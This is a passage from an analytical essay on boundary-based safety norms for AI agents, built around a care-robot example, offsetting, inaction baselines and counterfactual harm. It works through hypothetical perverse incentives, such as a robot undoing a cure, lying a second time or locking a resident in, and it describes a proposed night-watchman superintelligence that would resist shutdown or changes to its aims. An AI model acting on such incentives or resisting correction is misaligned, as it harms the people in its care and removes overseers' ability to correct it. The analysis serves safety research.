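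An exemption for emergencies would help. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* has a similar case, in which a parent breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital and there is no reason to punish them. But the exemption should apply only when the harm is necessary for the benefit and the benefit is large. Deigan (2021), in *Offsetting Harm*, holds that a doctor may amputate your leg without permission to save your life, but may not take your right leg to save your left. Nor may the doctor take a leg for a modest benefit to themselves and then save your life by an unrelated procedure.

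Teaching is safe only if the designer's model of the resident includes learning, even though lessons reach the resident through their senses. Suppose the robot teaches a resident of 85 to cook, but the designer fitted the model to people who rarely take up anything new at that age, so it predicts a ready meal every evening. Each home-cooked dinner is then a prediction error that wouldn't have occurred without the robot. Under a history-wide rule that counts such errors, the robot does better if it gets rid of the recipe book and the resident goes back to ready meals.

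With persuasion, the good effect and the violation can be hard to separate. Suppose the robot frightens the resident out of smoking with made-up statistics, and the rule treats deception as a violation. If the designer measures the damage by how far the resident's behaviour departs from what it would have been, the robot can reduce the measured damage by talking the resident back into smoking, even if that takes more made-up statistics. Under a plain count of violations, the second set of lies is another violation. We want the robot to admit that it made up the statistics. The resident can then decide again with the right figures, and may well decide not to smoke.

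### Can the robot make amends?

Catching the cart prevents a violation, but bringing the resident flowers after the cart has hit them doesn't. Deigan gives the example of someone who picks up a loaded gun, unloads it and then pulls the trigger. Unloading the gun stops that trigger-pull from doing harm, while unloading somebody else's gun would not. Similarly, the robot can avoid having the collision counted as its violation only by stopping the cart it pushed.

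The argument about the cure relied on a running total that never falls. Letting the total fall when the robot makes amends would give it a reason to help the people it has hurt. But suppose the robot treats an unconscious resident, loses 10 points, and can get them back by "restoring" the resident to how they were before. Then it also has a reason to undo the treatment, just as it would under the condition penalty.

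A total that falls with repayment also changes what the rule means. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick pictures a line around each person that limits what others may do to them, and asks whether crossing it is forbidden or merely requires compensation. Consent opens the border, so the question concerns crossings without consent. Nozick defines full compensation by a comparison. If Y does something to X, a payment fully compensates X if

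X's position with Y's act and the payment ≥ X's position with neither

The right-hand side is a baseline. Nozick admits to ignoring the general problems with such comparisons, but he mentions a familiar one. If X's situation was already getting worse, the baseline could be either the situation X was in or the one X was heading towards.

Suppose the resident could walk 1,000 metres on Monday, and a bad knee would have reduced that to 600 by Friday. The cart hits them on Monday, and on Friday they can walk only 400. The robot owes them for 200 metres under the initial inaction baseline, which is how far they could have walked on Friday without the collision, and for 600 under the starting-state baseline, which is how far they could walk before it. Both baselines appear in a book about political philosophy written decades before the AI safety example of a vase on a conveyor belt.

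Nozick also has to decide what to assume about the victim's behaviour. Suppose the resident could have limited the damage by resting but went dancing instead. On Nozick's tentative answer, the robot owes compensation for how much worse off a reasonably prudent resident would have been. This adds a model of sensible behaviour to the baseline, much as Dalrymple's definition relies on a model of typical behaviour.

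Even when the amount of compensation is settled, Nozick gives several reasons not to permit every boundary crossing that comes with a payment. One is that full compensation gives the whole profit to the person who crosses the boundary. Suppose the robot's manufacturer would pay up to $500 to put a sensor under the resident's skin, and the resident would accept $200. If the manufacturer may insert the sensor first and pay afterwards, full compensation is $200 and the manufacturer keeps the other $300. If it had to ask first, the resident could have bargained for more than $200.

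Another reason is the fear people would feel if attacks were allowed as long as victims were compensated. Someone who hears that a neighbour got $2,000 for a broken arm may think the neighbour was lucky. But the same person would spend an anxious month if a stranger said he might break their arm and would pay $2,000 if he did. People who were never attacked would be afraid too, and no particular attacker would owe them compensation for that fear. A robot that was free to hurt people whenever it could pay compensation could cause the same fear.

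Nozick allows some crossings with later compensation, where asking first is impossible or very difficult and the act isn't of a kind that people dread. Treating an unconscious patient fits this description fairly well. But Nozick doesn't find a precise principle for when the benefits are large enough. For the robot, it is safer to make repair a separate duty that never reduces its count of violations. If the cart hits the resident, the robot must call for help because it owes the resident that, but the violation stays on its record.

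### Offsetting in ethics

Ethicists use "offsetting" for something closer to making amends. *Moral offsetting* (Foerster, 2019) describes the idea that good actions can make up for bad ones, roughly as carbon offsets make up for emissions, for example when a meat eater donates to an animal charity. Alexander, in *Axiology, Morality, Law*, accepts offsets for carbon but not for destroying a city with a nuclear weapon. *Carbon Offsetting* (2024) argues that emitting and then offsetting never has quite the same result as not emitting, and that the net result isn't all that matters.

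Some of the cases in this literature have the same structure as the cure. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when a risky action and a risk-reducing one are permissible as a pair. Brian Berkey's reply, *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, describes one of their examples, in which a man goes boating and releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, raising the expected number of cancer deaths downstream by one. He also runs an extractor that removes 100 units. Nobody faces more risk than if he had done neither, and the pair seems permissible.

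Suppose the people downstream have hired him to remove 100 units. He removes them, collects the money, then goes boating and puts 100 units back. The river is again as it would have been without him, but this time he has cheated his customers. The robot that collects 20 points for a cure and then restores the illness does the same thing.

Barry and Cullity deal with this by adding a second baseline that includes whatever the person was independently obliged to do. The boat trip adds one full expected death when measured against a river without the 100 units. The same change repairs the condition penalty. If the baseline is the resident after the cure, leaving the cure in place incurs no penalty and nets 20 points, while reinfecting them after a day loses 1 point for each of the other 29 days and nets −9. With this fix, though, the designer has to write the robot's obligations into the baseline.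 If the robot clears up a rash that nobody asked it to treat, the baseline still includes the rash, and the penalty gives the robot a reason to bring it back.

Barry and Cullity also consider a man who pays a neighbour to cancel a boat trip and then makes an equally dirty trip himself. Total pollution is unchanged, but they give him no credit for this, and use a further baseline that also leaves out the neighbour's trip. Berkey thinks this is too strict. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of pollution, and both men want to make trips that would add 100 units each. For $100, the first man can extract 100 units, which leaves 1,100 after both trips. Or he can spend $50 to keep his neighbour at home and $50 to extract 50 units, which leaves 1,050. Under Barry and Cullity's baselines, the first plan is permissible and the second is not, although the second is better for everyone downstream.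 Berkey would instead require him to spend at least the cost of full extraction on whichever mix of the two measures reduces the risk most.

It also matters who benefits. Barry and Cullity's character Greg pollutes one river and cleans another, which doesn't help the people on the first. A robot that fills the resident's flat with cleaning fumes and filters the air next door has the same problem, so a single total for all protected agents isn't enough. Delays in offsetting matter too, though sometimes only a little. Barry and Cullity use an estimate that one person's lifetime emissions deprive others of about six months of life, mostly because the gases stay in the air for over 1,000 years. If offsets lag a year behind the emissions, the expected loss falls to about four hours.

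Deigan would assess each harm separately, even when only one person is affected. In Deigan's example, someone is about to get a painful shock from another person's machine, and the shock is worse the more weight there is on a scale. A bystander puts a red one-pound weight on the scale and takes a blue one off, because they prefer the blue one. This seems permissible, although the red weight does make the shock worse and removing the blue one doesn't change that. But it would be wrong to stop the shock and then give the victim an identical one yourself. Deigan explains the difference with a constraint on your net contribution to each particular harm, regardless of what else you have done for the victim. By this standard, a robot that sedates the resident against their will cannot offset that harm by having cured their infection.

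The constraint can let the robot undo its own good work. If a treatment halves the infection, the robot's net contribution to that harm is negative. The robot could then worsen the same infection to its old level without breaking the rule, because its net contribution would be zero. If the infection had cleared up completely, giving the resident a new one would presumably be wrong, like the second shock. Whether the robot may undo its work therefore depends on whether the illness is still the same one, and Deigan says that a full theory would need an account of what a harm is. A running total that never falls avoids this question, because it counts any deliberate worsening as a violation, however much the robot had helped before.

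## Does a rule against violating boundaries give a reason to stop other agents?

Suppose a visitor plans to slip a sedative into the resident's tea on each of the next five evenings. The care robot finds out and could stop the visitor by locking them in the garage for the week. A rule that counts everyone's violations gives the robot a reason to do this, but a rule that counts only the robot's own violations does not. Nobody seems to have formally tested boundary rules for interference, so the care robot cases and their numbers are original to this report.

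The test from Krakovna and colleagues deletes the reward for the task and asks whether doing nothing is still the best policy. Take a non-violation norm that costs the robot 10 points for each violation it commits. With no task, the value of a policy π is

W(π) = −10 · V(π)

where V(π) is the expected number of violations that the robot itself commits, with later ones counting somewhat less. W can never be above zero. A robot that stands still all week violates nothing and scores exactly zero, so no other policy does better and the norm passes the test. Locking up the visitor would cost the robot 10 points.

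Krakovna and colleagues' proof for their method covers only deterministic worlds. The norm doesn't need that restriction, because nothing the visitors do can lower the score of a robot that stands still. But it does require that standing still violates no boundary. This condition fails if the robot has already pushed a laundry cart towards the resident, but in that case we want the robot to act.

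A designer could accidentally turn the norm into a goal of protecting boundaries. Critch's infiltration measures the influence of the whole environment on the resident, including the visitor and the germs on the visitor's hands. A robot that loses points for the resident's total infiltration therefore loses points for what the visitor and the germs do, even if its designer only wanted to keep the robot itself from doing harm.

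Under a boundary-protection goal with the same 10 points per violation, standing still scores −50 for five violations and locking up the visitor scores −10 for one. Doing nothing is no longer the best policy, so the goal fails the test. Discounting future violations by 1% per step helps little, because the robot would still lock up the visitor as much as 160 steps before the five violations. How violations are counted matters more. If each of five days in the garage counts as a separate violation, confinement also scores −50 and the robot gains nothing by it.

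The robot may also be able to turn the visitor away at the door. People aren't normally free to walk into a stranger's home, so this probably violates no boundary of the visitor's and carries no penalty. But then the robot has a reason to turn away everyone who might do harm. If one visitor in a thousand is dangerous, the robot loses 0.01 points on average by letting a visitor in, and a robot with no other goal would keep out all thousand. Lakin, in *Plausibility of cyborgism for protecting boundaries?* (2024), compares this kind of protection to keeping a child indoors all day.

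But failing the test isn't always a fault. The test treats the drugged tea like the customer's sushi, because both happen by default. Most people would want somebody to stop the visitor, and would object only to some ways of doing it.

### Constraints and goals

Nozick drew the same distinction for people in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. A side constraint limits what you may do in pursuit of any goal. If the goal is instead to minimize rights violations, the result is what Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights", under which you should violate one person's rights whenever this prevents more violations elsewhere.

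The familiar view that you may not kill one person to stop somebody else from killing five treats the ban on killing as a side constraint. Nozick's example, which the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) retells, is a mob whose rampage someone could prevent by violating the rights of one innocent person. Course notes from Pomona College add that a sheriff in this position may save the mob's victims if he can do so without breaking a constraint, but isn't required to. Similarly, the norm permits the care robot to warn the resident about the tea, but doesn't give it a reason to.

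The constraint, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* presents it, covers only unprovoked killing, and the visitor with the sedative isn't an innocent bystander. A designer could likewise exempt force against attackers from the robot's norm. But the robot would then have to decide who is an attacker before any attack, and a mistake would put an innocent visitor in the garage. Nozick also allows that a constraint might be overridden to avert a catastrophe. The entry criticizes him for never explaining why the constraint should hold in every lesser case, so a designer can't use the theory to decide where to put such an exception.

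Nozick and the anarchists he argues against agree that a right not to be attacked doesn't include a right to protection from attack. People have to get protection some other way, usually by contract. The resident could likewise appoint the robot as a guard. The robot's task would then include stopping the visitor, and the formal test, which deletes the task, would no longer count stopping the visitor as interference. The non-violation norm would still limit the means, so the robot could warn the resident or offer to make fresh tea, but couldn't lock anyone in the garage.

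### May the robot take the sushi?

A rule that gives an agent no reason to interfere can still permit interference. In the 2020 version of the Sushi world, reaching the dish required a detour, so even an agent with no penalty left it alone, as would a robot under a non-violation norm. But if the dish were on the shortest path to the goal, the robot would gain by knocking it off the belt, and the norm would prevent this only if taking someone's food violated their boundary.

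Dalrymple's verdict on destroying all of a person's food sources, in the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, implies that a customer's boundary almost surely isn't violated when their dish disappears from the belt. Dalrymple gives no reason, but the verdict fits the definition. The customer sees the empty belt, stays hungry and looks for something else to eat, just as a model of typical people would predict. An inaction baseline can do better here because the customer eats in that baseline, so the uneaten meal can count as a deviation.

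The gap allows harms much larger than a missed meal. A commenter on *Protecting agent boundaries* points out that someone could starve you by emptying the local supermarkets, or wipe out humanity by blocking the sun. Lakin answers that emptying the shops might violate a boundary, though probably the farmer's and not yours. But then the rule protects the customer only if the harm happens to violate someone else's boundary. If the restaurant's owner lets the robot clear the belt, the customer still goes hungry even though the robot has violated nobody's property rights.

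Dalrymple's separate goals, such as clean water and food, are meant to fill this gap. A commenter on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubts that any finite list of rules would be enough, and thinks following only a rule such as "don't interfere with others' boundaries" could lead to a dystopia.

The positive goals can make the robot interfere again. Suppose it loses a point for every day the kitchen has no food. If the shops are open, it can let the resident eat the last slice of cake and then buy more food. If snow has closed the road, it scores higher by hiding the cake, which is what it did under the starting-state baseline. A goal of making food available for the resident to eat would be safer than a goal of keeping food in stock, but it would still give the robot a reason to keep hungry guests out of the kitchen.

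Another way to protect the sushi is to draw the boundary more widely. Critch's *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) does this by defining stealing as violating an agent's "resource boundaries" without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The essay builds on Schelling points, the answers that people converge on when they want to agree but can't communicate, such as meeting at the Eiffel Tower when they know only that they are meeting in Paris. Critch argues that "stealing is bad" is among the moral answers a vast range of civilisations would give if they were all trying to give the same one.

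A customer who has watched the sushi approach expects to get it, so knocking it off the belt plausibly counts as stealing in this sense. But the definition depends on what people expect. Critch leaves out stable predation and parasitism because everyone involved can anticipate them. If a robot cleared the belt every day, customers would stop expecting the sushi, and taking it would no longer count as stealing.

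### The locked door

A non-violation norm can also give a robot an indirect reason to restrict people. Suppose the robot carries laundry along a hall past the resident's bedroom. On 2% of trips the resident steps out, and if the robot is hurrying, they collide. A collision is a violation with a penalty of 10 points, so hurrying loses an average of 0.2 points per trip. Going slowly avoids collisions but loses 0.15 points in time. Locking the bedroom door for a minute also prevents collisions and loses only 0.05 points in time, so the robot scores best by locking the door.

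| Average points lost per trip | No rule | Only collisions count | Collisions and locking count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Go slowly | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Lock the door, then hurry | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10.05 |

Without any rule, the robot hurries to deliver the laundry and leaves the door alone. A rule against collisions makes locking the door its best option. The formal test doesn't reveal this incentive because it considers a robot with no task, which can stand still. The incentive comes from combining the rule with the task, so a designer has to check the two together.

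The robot goes slowly if locking the door is also a violation, which depends on the definition. Dalrymple's house enclosed in concrete probably counts as a violation, and a locked bedroom door is a smaller version of it. If the boundary model gives a 99% chance that someone who turns the handle gets out, a resident who tries the locked door produces an error of about 6.6 bits. There is no error if the resident sleeps through the whole minute. Since the resident tries the door on only 2% of trips, the average error per trip is about 0.13 bits, which a designer might dismiss as noise.

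The result of Critch's formula depends on what counts as an action. If the resident's action is pushing against the door, the lock affects them only through what they feel and see, and infiltration is zero. If the action is walking into the hall, the lock prevents it without going through the resident's senses, and infiltration can be positive.

Locking someone in is wrong because they couldn't leave if they wanted to, and neither calculation accounts for this. A designer should count the locked door as a violation whenever the resident hasn't agreed to it and can't open it from the inside, even if they never try the handle. The robot may still ask the resident to wait a minute, since a request reaches them through their hearing and they can ignore it.

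Dalrymple's definition does not exclude effects that pass through other people. If the robot lets in a visitor who then drugs the tea, opening the door has made the boundary model's errors worse. Banning every action with any chance of such a result would stop the robot from ever answering the door. The designer could exempt harm that the visitor chooses to do, but the robot could then get other people to do what it may not do itself, as Turner found with impact measures.

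### Giving an AI the job of protection

The case for a goal of protecting boundaries is that one well-behaved AI doesn't protect anybody from other AIs. In the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, a participant replies to Dalrymple that advertisers have a direct incentive to violate people's boundaries, and asks for a method that helps against anyone who violates them.

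Dalrymple has proposed both kinds of rule. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* collects several of these statements. In January 2023, Dalrymple's favourite target for an advanced AI was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which is far less ambitious than giving it all human values. A month later, Dalrymple wrote that a night watchman must be able to threaten force credibly, though perhaps only to defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. But *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) gives the ultimate goal as formalising injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and possibly against excluding humans from cooperation. This is closer to Nozick's side constraints, because injunctions restrict what the AI itself may do.

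Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin, in a summary of Dalrymple's plan that Lakin also quotes, expect the plan to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics. Pandemics are a real version of the choice between one violation and five. An infected person may infect five others without meaning any harm, so an AI that minimises violations has a reason to confine that person by force. Lakin disagrees with giving an AI the task of minimising violations but shares the hope that boundaries can supply a minimal morality for early AI systems.

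Dalrymple's night watchman wouldn't simply add up violations, because its score depends only on the worst-off citizen. This changes some of the results:

| Event | Score by total violations | Score by the worst-off citizen |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker violates five people once each | −5 | −1 |
| The watchman confines that attacker first | −1 | −1 |
| An attacker violates one person five times | −5 | −5 |
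| The watchman confines that attacker first | −1 | −1 |
| One person suffers five violations that the watchman can't prevent | −5 | −5 |
| The same, and the watchman confines four strangers | −9 | −5 |

If its score is that of the worst-off person, the watchman has no reason to confine one person to spare five others a single violation each. But once somebody is badly off, the watchman can violate everyone else's boundaries almost as much without lowering its score. The unreachability measure has the same defect, because once one vase is broken, breaking more adds no penalty.

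The score also counts access to natural resources. If taking someone's water, like taking their food, violates no boundary, the watchman has a reason to take water from a household with plenty and give it to one with none. Many people would welcome that, but Nozick's minimal state doesn't redistribute. Dalrymple only sketched this score in a 2022 tweet. A designer could repair these problems, for instance by combining a cap on violations per person with a penalty for the total.

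Lakin's *Protecting agent boundaries* compares ways of protecting people using the example of a sword stabbing a cat. For this to happen, there must be a sword, the sword and the cat must meet, and the cat must fail to defend itself. A protector can therefore remove threats, prevent collisions, or make potential victims better at defending themselves. The first two usually mean restricting someone else. Lakin's examples include traffic lights, witness protection, predictive policing, and fictional societies that eliminate potential psychopaths before they do anything. Vaccines and encryption protect people without restricting anybody, although vaccinating someone against their will would violate their boundary.

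Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes a protector on a much larger scale, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with the narrow job of keeping the peace between countries. The proposal assumes that people have basically worked out how to align such a system. The watchman would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, but leave individual murders to national governments. It is designed to interfere with other agents, but the means it may use are constrained. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would first warn Russia that the invasion couldn't succeed and then, if necessary, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

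Besides stopping attacks, Neyman's watchman would also prevent or audit the training of rival superintelligences, and resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims unless they followed procedures agreed in advance. Training a model or pressing an off switch needn't violate anyone's boundary, but the watchman has a reason to stop such actions because they could leave it unable to protect people later. Nozick's theory has a similar difficulty, because a protection agency becomes a state only if it closes down or controls its competitors, including peaceful ones. Anarchists object that this violates the competitors' rights.

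A protector of countries must also know which borders to defend. Neyman considers an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, as a regrettable concession to gain China's support. A commenter notes that war is currently the last resort when negotiations fail, so a ban on war requires some other fallback. The commenter suggests that existing property rights without war might be an adequate fallback on Earth, but nothing comparable exists for unclaimed resources in space. This fallback is the disagreement point that Critch originally used boundaries to determine, but here somebody has to choose it before the protector can act.

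In a 2026 essay, Critch takes a position between self-restraint and policing everyone. Critch favours norms against stealing at every scale, under which the members of a group also try to stop their own group from stealing from others, but argues that threatening another civilisation with lethal force to impose your own values would itself be bad. Critch thinks some self-defence is probably good but doesn't know how much. These judgements concern what counts for or against an action, other things being equal, so they don't settle whether an agent may commit one violation to prevent five.

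### The surgeon and the overzealous protector

In Dalrymple's example, an overzealous protector stops a surgeon from cutting out a patient's tumour. This problem arises only for boundary-protection goals. A protector that counts every cut as a violation has a reason to stop the surgeon, but a robot that is only required not to violate boundaries itself has no reason to intervene.

The obvious reply is that the patient agreed. Consent also matters in this way in Nozick's theory, where two boxers waive their rights not to be hit on the nose. But a protector has to judge whether other people have consented, and it may not have heard what they said to each other. Suppose that for every real violation there are 1,000 crossings that people have agreed to, such as injections, haircuts and hugs, and that the protector misjudges consent 1% of the time. It then blocks about ten welcome crossings for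 every violation it prevents. A robot that only has to respect boundaries needs to judge consent only for its own actions, and it can ask first.

The boundary protocols that Dalrymple attributes to Critch could reduce these errors. If a patient signed a consent form that the protector could verify, the protector wouldn't have to infer from the scene whether the person holding a knife had the patient's consent. The protocol would also need to exclude forged and coerced signatures. People would still disagree about some cases of genuine consent. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asks whether euthanasia would always be a violation if bodily boundaries depend on the continuation of life.

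Lakin warns that anyone who unquestioningly accepts what people declare to be their boundaries can "get mugged too easily". A neighbour could declare that the sound of the resident's piano violates their boundary, and a protector that accepted this would stop the resident from playing. Lakin generally thinks that people who are distracted should become less distractible, but makes exceptions for cases such as an airhorn blown into someone's ear.

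Strengthening people's own defences avoids much of this, because the patient can lower a defence for the surgeon and keep it up against an attacker, without a protector having to tell the two apart. But a commenter on *Protecting agent boundaries* objects that people have used nearly every means of defence to attack others. Lakin accepts the worry but points out that encryption is an exception, since being able to keep a secret doesn't help you read anyone else's. Lakin also suggests an AI assistant that filters out manipulative information before it reaches a person. Such an assistant would control much of what its user perceives, so it would protect the user only if they could inspect the filter and switch it off.

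## What is the undisturbed state of a protected agent?

Whether a care robot must only refrain from violating the resident's boundary or must also guard it, its designer has to decide what the resident's life would look like without any violation. This undisturbed state could be any of the following:

- the resident's present condition, say living at home and able to walk 600 metres
- the life the resident would have had if the robot had never acted
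- the life the resident would have if the robot skipped only its latest action
- typical conditions, meaning the way people like the resident usually live
- any life in which the resident's own decision rule keeps running, wherever it leads
- whatever the resident can claim by right or by agreement
- whatever the resident expected the robot to do

Nobody seems to have tested all seven on the same cases, so the verdicts below are original. The cases put an AI in several roles. As a builder, it pours concrete round a house with someone inside, or adds a second layer round a prisoner whom someone else has already walled in. As a nurse, it gives a patient a drug they asked for, which slows their illness but doesn't stop it. As a tutor, it cancels a six-year-old's reading lessons for a year. In the last two cases it lets a patient die whom it could have treated, first as the doctor on duty and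 then as a passing delivery robot. The table shows whether the person ends up with less than in the undisturbed state.

| Undisturbed state | Free person walled in | Prisoner walled in again | Drug slows illness | Child misses lessons | Doctor doesn't treat | Passer-by doesn't treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present condition | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI never acted | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
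| AI skipped its latest action | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Typical conditions | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| Own decision rule runs | Depends | Depends | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Right or agreement | Yes | Depends | No | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| Expectation | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A "yes" doesn't always mean that the AI is to blame. A prisoner, for example, has less freedom than people typically have, even if no AI played any part in the imprisonment.

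### A second layer of concrete

In the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Dalrymple said that walling in a free person probably pierces their boundary, but that putting another wall around a prisoner doesn't, because it adds no prediction error.

These verdicts rest on two undisturbed states at once. Both people have lost their freedom compared with typical life, but only the free person has lost anything compared with what would have happened without the AI's action. If a designer dropped the second comparison, the AI would be answerable for every prisoner in the world. But that comparison also lets an AI do almost anything to a person whose life is already ruined.

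The verdict on the prisoner assumes that the first wall would have stayed up. Suppose rescuers arrive on Friday morning and need a day to drill through each wall. The second wall then makes no difference on Wednesday, but it keeps the prisoner inside for all of Saturday. An AI that checks its effects only a day ahead would find no violation.

It also matters who built the first wall. If the AI built it on Monday and adds the second layer on Tuesday, the prisoner would still be confined without Tuesday's work, so a baseline that omits only the latest action doesn't count that work as further interference. If the AI had never acted, the prisoner would be free. When the AI itself has imprisoned someone, the baseline therefore has to go back to before the AI's first action.

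The prisoner's problem also arises in the theory of coercion. Nozick discusses a slave whose owner beats him every day and proposes to skip a beating in return for a service. The proposal is an offer compared with the normal course of events, but a threat compared with the morally expected one, in which the slave is neither beaten nor enslaved. Nozick takes as the baseline whichever course the recipient prefers, so he counts the proposal as a threat. The prisoner would likewise choose a baseline of freedom. Critics object to letting the recipient's preference set the baseline, and the rule would be awkward for a robot too, since a resident could prefer a baseline in which the robot does whatever they ask.

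### Illness and childhood

Suppose the patient can walk 600 metres today, and in a year will be able to walk 200 metres without the drug or 400 with it. If the undisturbed state is the patient's present condition, no one can obey a rule against leaving them below it, because even the best treatment leaves them 200 metres short. Under either inaction baseline, the drug sensibly counts as a gain of 200 metres.

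The child's case poses the opposite problem. At seven she reads as well as she did at six, so nothing has changed for the worse, but the AI has deprived her of a year of learning. For both people, the undisturbed state has to be a course of life that includes decline or growth, rather than their condition at a single moment.

Typical conditions can supply such a course only after someone has chosen a comparison group. The patient on the drug is doing badly for their age but well for someone with their illness. Some comparison groups can also make mistreatment count as normal. If most care homes locked residents in at six in the evening, a model of typical care-home residents would predict that they stay in, and a robot that locked the door would cause no error, whereas a model of typical adults would predict that some go out.

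The child's own decision rule is no better as a standard, because education is supposed to change it. If she refused every lesson at six, an AI could cancel them all and leave her rule undisturbed. Critch has asked where principles for good changes in preferences could come from, if not from people's existing preferences, and regards openness to influence as part of how humans cooperate. Until someone supplies such principles, this standard works best for adults whose decision rules are fairly settled.

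### Harm compared with a default action

The most developed mathematics for this kind of comparison comes from Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*. It defines the harm an action did to a person by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action:

harm = Σ P(y* | what actually happened) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome and U(y) is how good it is for the person. Each y* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and P is its probability given everything we know about the actual case. The "max" prevents possible outcomes worse than the actual one from canceling out the better ones, much as relative reachability counts only losses.

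Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80 of 100 patients survive. But the 20 who die after treatment 1 would all have died without it, whereas 10 of the 20 who die after treatment 2 would have lived. If the default is no treatment and survival is worth 1, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

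According to Richens and colleagues, doctors prefer treatment 1, but a system that only maximises survival ranks the two treatments equally. The researchers therefore subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the system's aversion to harm. The result has the same form as the penalised reward of an impact measure, with the default action as the baseline.

The result depends heavily on the default. The first row below comes from Richens and colleagues, and the other two follow from their model of the disease:

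| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

If a hospital's standard practice is treatment 2 and the designer makes this the default, treatment 1 counts as harmful even though it never causes a death, because 16 in 100 patients die after it who would have survived treatment 2. Treatment 2 can't count as harmful, because it is being compared with itself.

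Richens and colleagues say they have no general method for choosing the default. They treat it as part of the question, just as a drug trial has to specify whether it compares a new drug with a placebo or with an older drug. This is reasonable for a statistician who knows which comparison the client wants, but a robot that has to decide for itself whether it is about to harm someone needs the default beforehand.

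Their examples show how much judgement it takes to choose the default. In one, a doctor fails to give the treatment that the guidelines require, and the default is the guideline treatment. In another, a doctor follows the guidelines and gives treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. Here the default is no treatment, because the question seems to be about the drug itself. Both choices give the intuitive answer, but the first makes the guidelines the standard and the second sets them aside. The formula can measure harm once people agree on a default, but it can't settle a dispute between a hospital and a family who want different defaults.

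The method can be useful when there is an agreed default. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with no drug as the default, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. In another example, an AI manages Alice's investment, and the default is to leave the investment as she made it. An AI that penalizes risk turns down a trade that would certainly earn her an extra $10, and if it is cautious enough, it cancels her investment. An AI that penalizes harm never cancels it, because it isn't penalized for losses Alice would have suffered anyway. However, if its aversion to harm is too low, it multiplies her stake by 20.

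Richens and colleagues also prove that a designer can't avoid such comparisons by rewarding good outcomes more cleverly. If an objective depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, then under mild conditions some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make that objective favour needless harm, even if the system retrains. Harm is "needless" if another action would have been less harmful and at least as good for the person on average. The proof uses their definition of harm, so it doesn't show which default is right, but it suggests that monitoring the resident's condition isn't enough.

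### Omission and pre-emption

The formula is a version of a popular view in philosophy. On this view, as Hanna states it in *Harm* (2015), an event is overall harmful for someone if they would be better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur. Such views are still dominant, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which announces a new criticism by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh. De Villiers-Botha reports in *Harm* (2018) that Ben Bradley considers this the most plausible account available but fatally flawed. The two flaws concern omission and pre-emption, and both affect rules for robots.

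Omission is a problem because failing to help someone isn't always harming them. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off if Batman hadn't kept them, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. By the same reasoning, a robot harms the resident with every treat it decides not to bake. Richens and colleagues avoid this by making "no gift" the default. In their variation, a shop assistant refuses to hand over clubs that the customer has already paid for. The default is then to hand them over, so refusing is harm. The default changes because the customer has a right to the clubs, not because the clubs or the customer's wishes are different.

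Pre-emption is a problem because a second threat can make the first count as harmless. In an example of Bradley's, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he wouldn't have been better off without the heart attack, and on this account the heart attack did him no harm.

This could become a practical problem in a home with several robots. Suppose each of two robots is set to lock the resident in if the other hasn't. The first robot locks the door at noon. If it had done nothing, the second would have locked the door a moment later, so the first has made no difference, and the second has done nothing. The resident is locked in, yet neither robot has violated anything under either inaction baseline.

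To deal with such cases, Richens and colleagues measure harm along chosen causal paths. They ask what would have happened if the first robot had stood still and the second had left the door alone, as it actually did. The resident would then have been free, so the first robot did harm. But this method sometimes gives the wrong answer. In one of their cases, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from taking $2. In another, she shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal diagram and the same ranking of outcomes, with 2 for no loss, 1 for what Alice did and 0 for what she prevented. In each case she did 1 unit of harm along the direct path and none overall. Richens and colleagues want the direct figure for the theft and the overall figure for the shooting, but the diagram and numbers can't determine which paths to use, because they are identical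 in both cases.

Daniel Immerman suggested comparing the actual outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, reply that this fails when an agent performs several actions at once. Suppose a care robot lifts a resident out of the bath with one arm and injects an unwanted sedative with the other. If the robot had done nothing, the resident would have spent the night in cold water, which is worse than being sedated in bed, so on Immerman's account the injection doesn't count as harm. To count it as harm, the designer has to compare the actual outcome with one in which the robot lifts but doesn't inject, which means deciding how to divide the robot's movements into separate actions.

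### A default level of well-being

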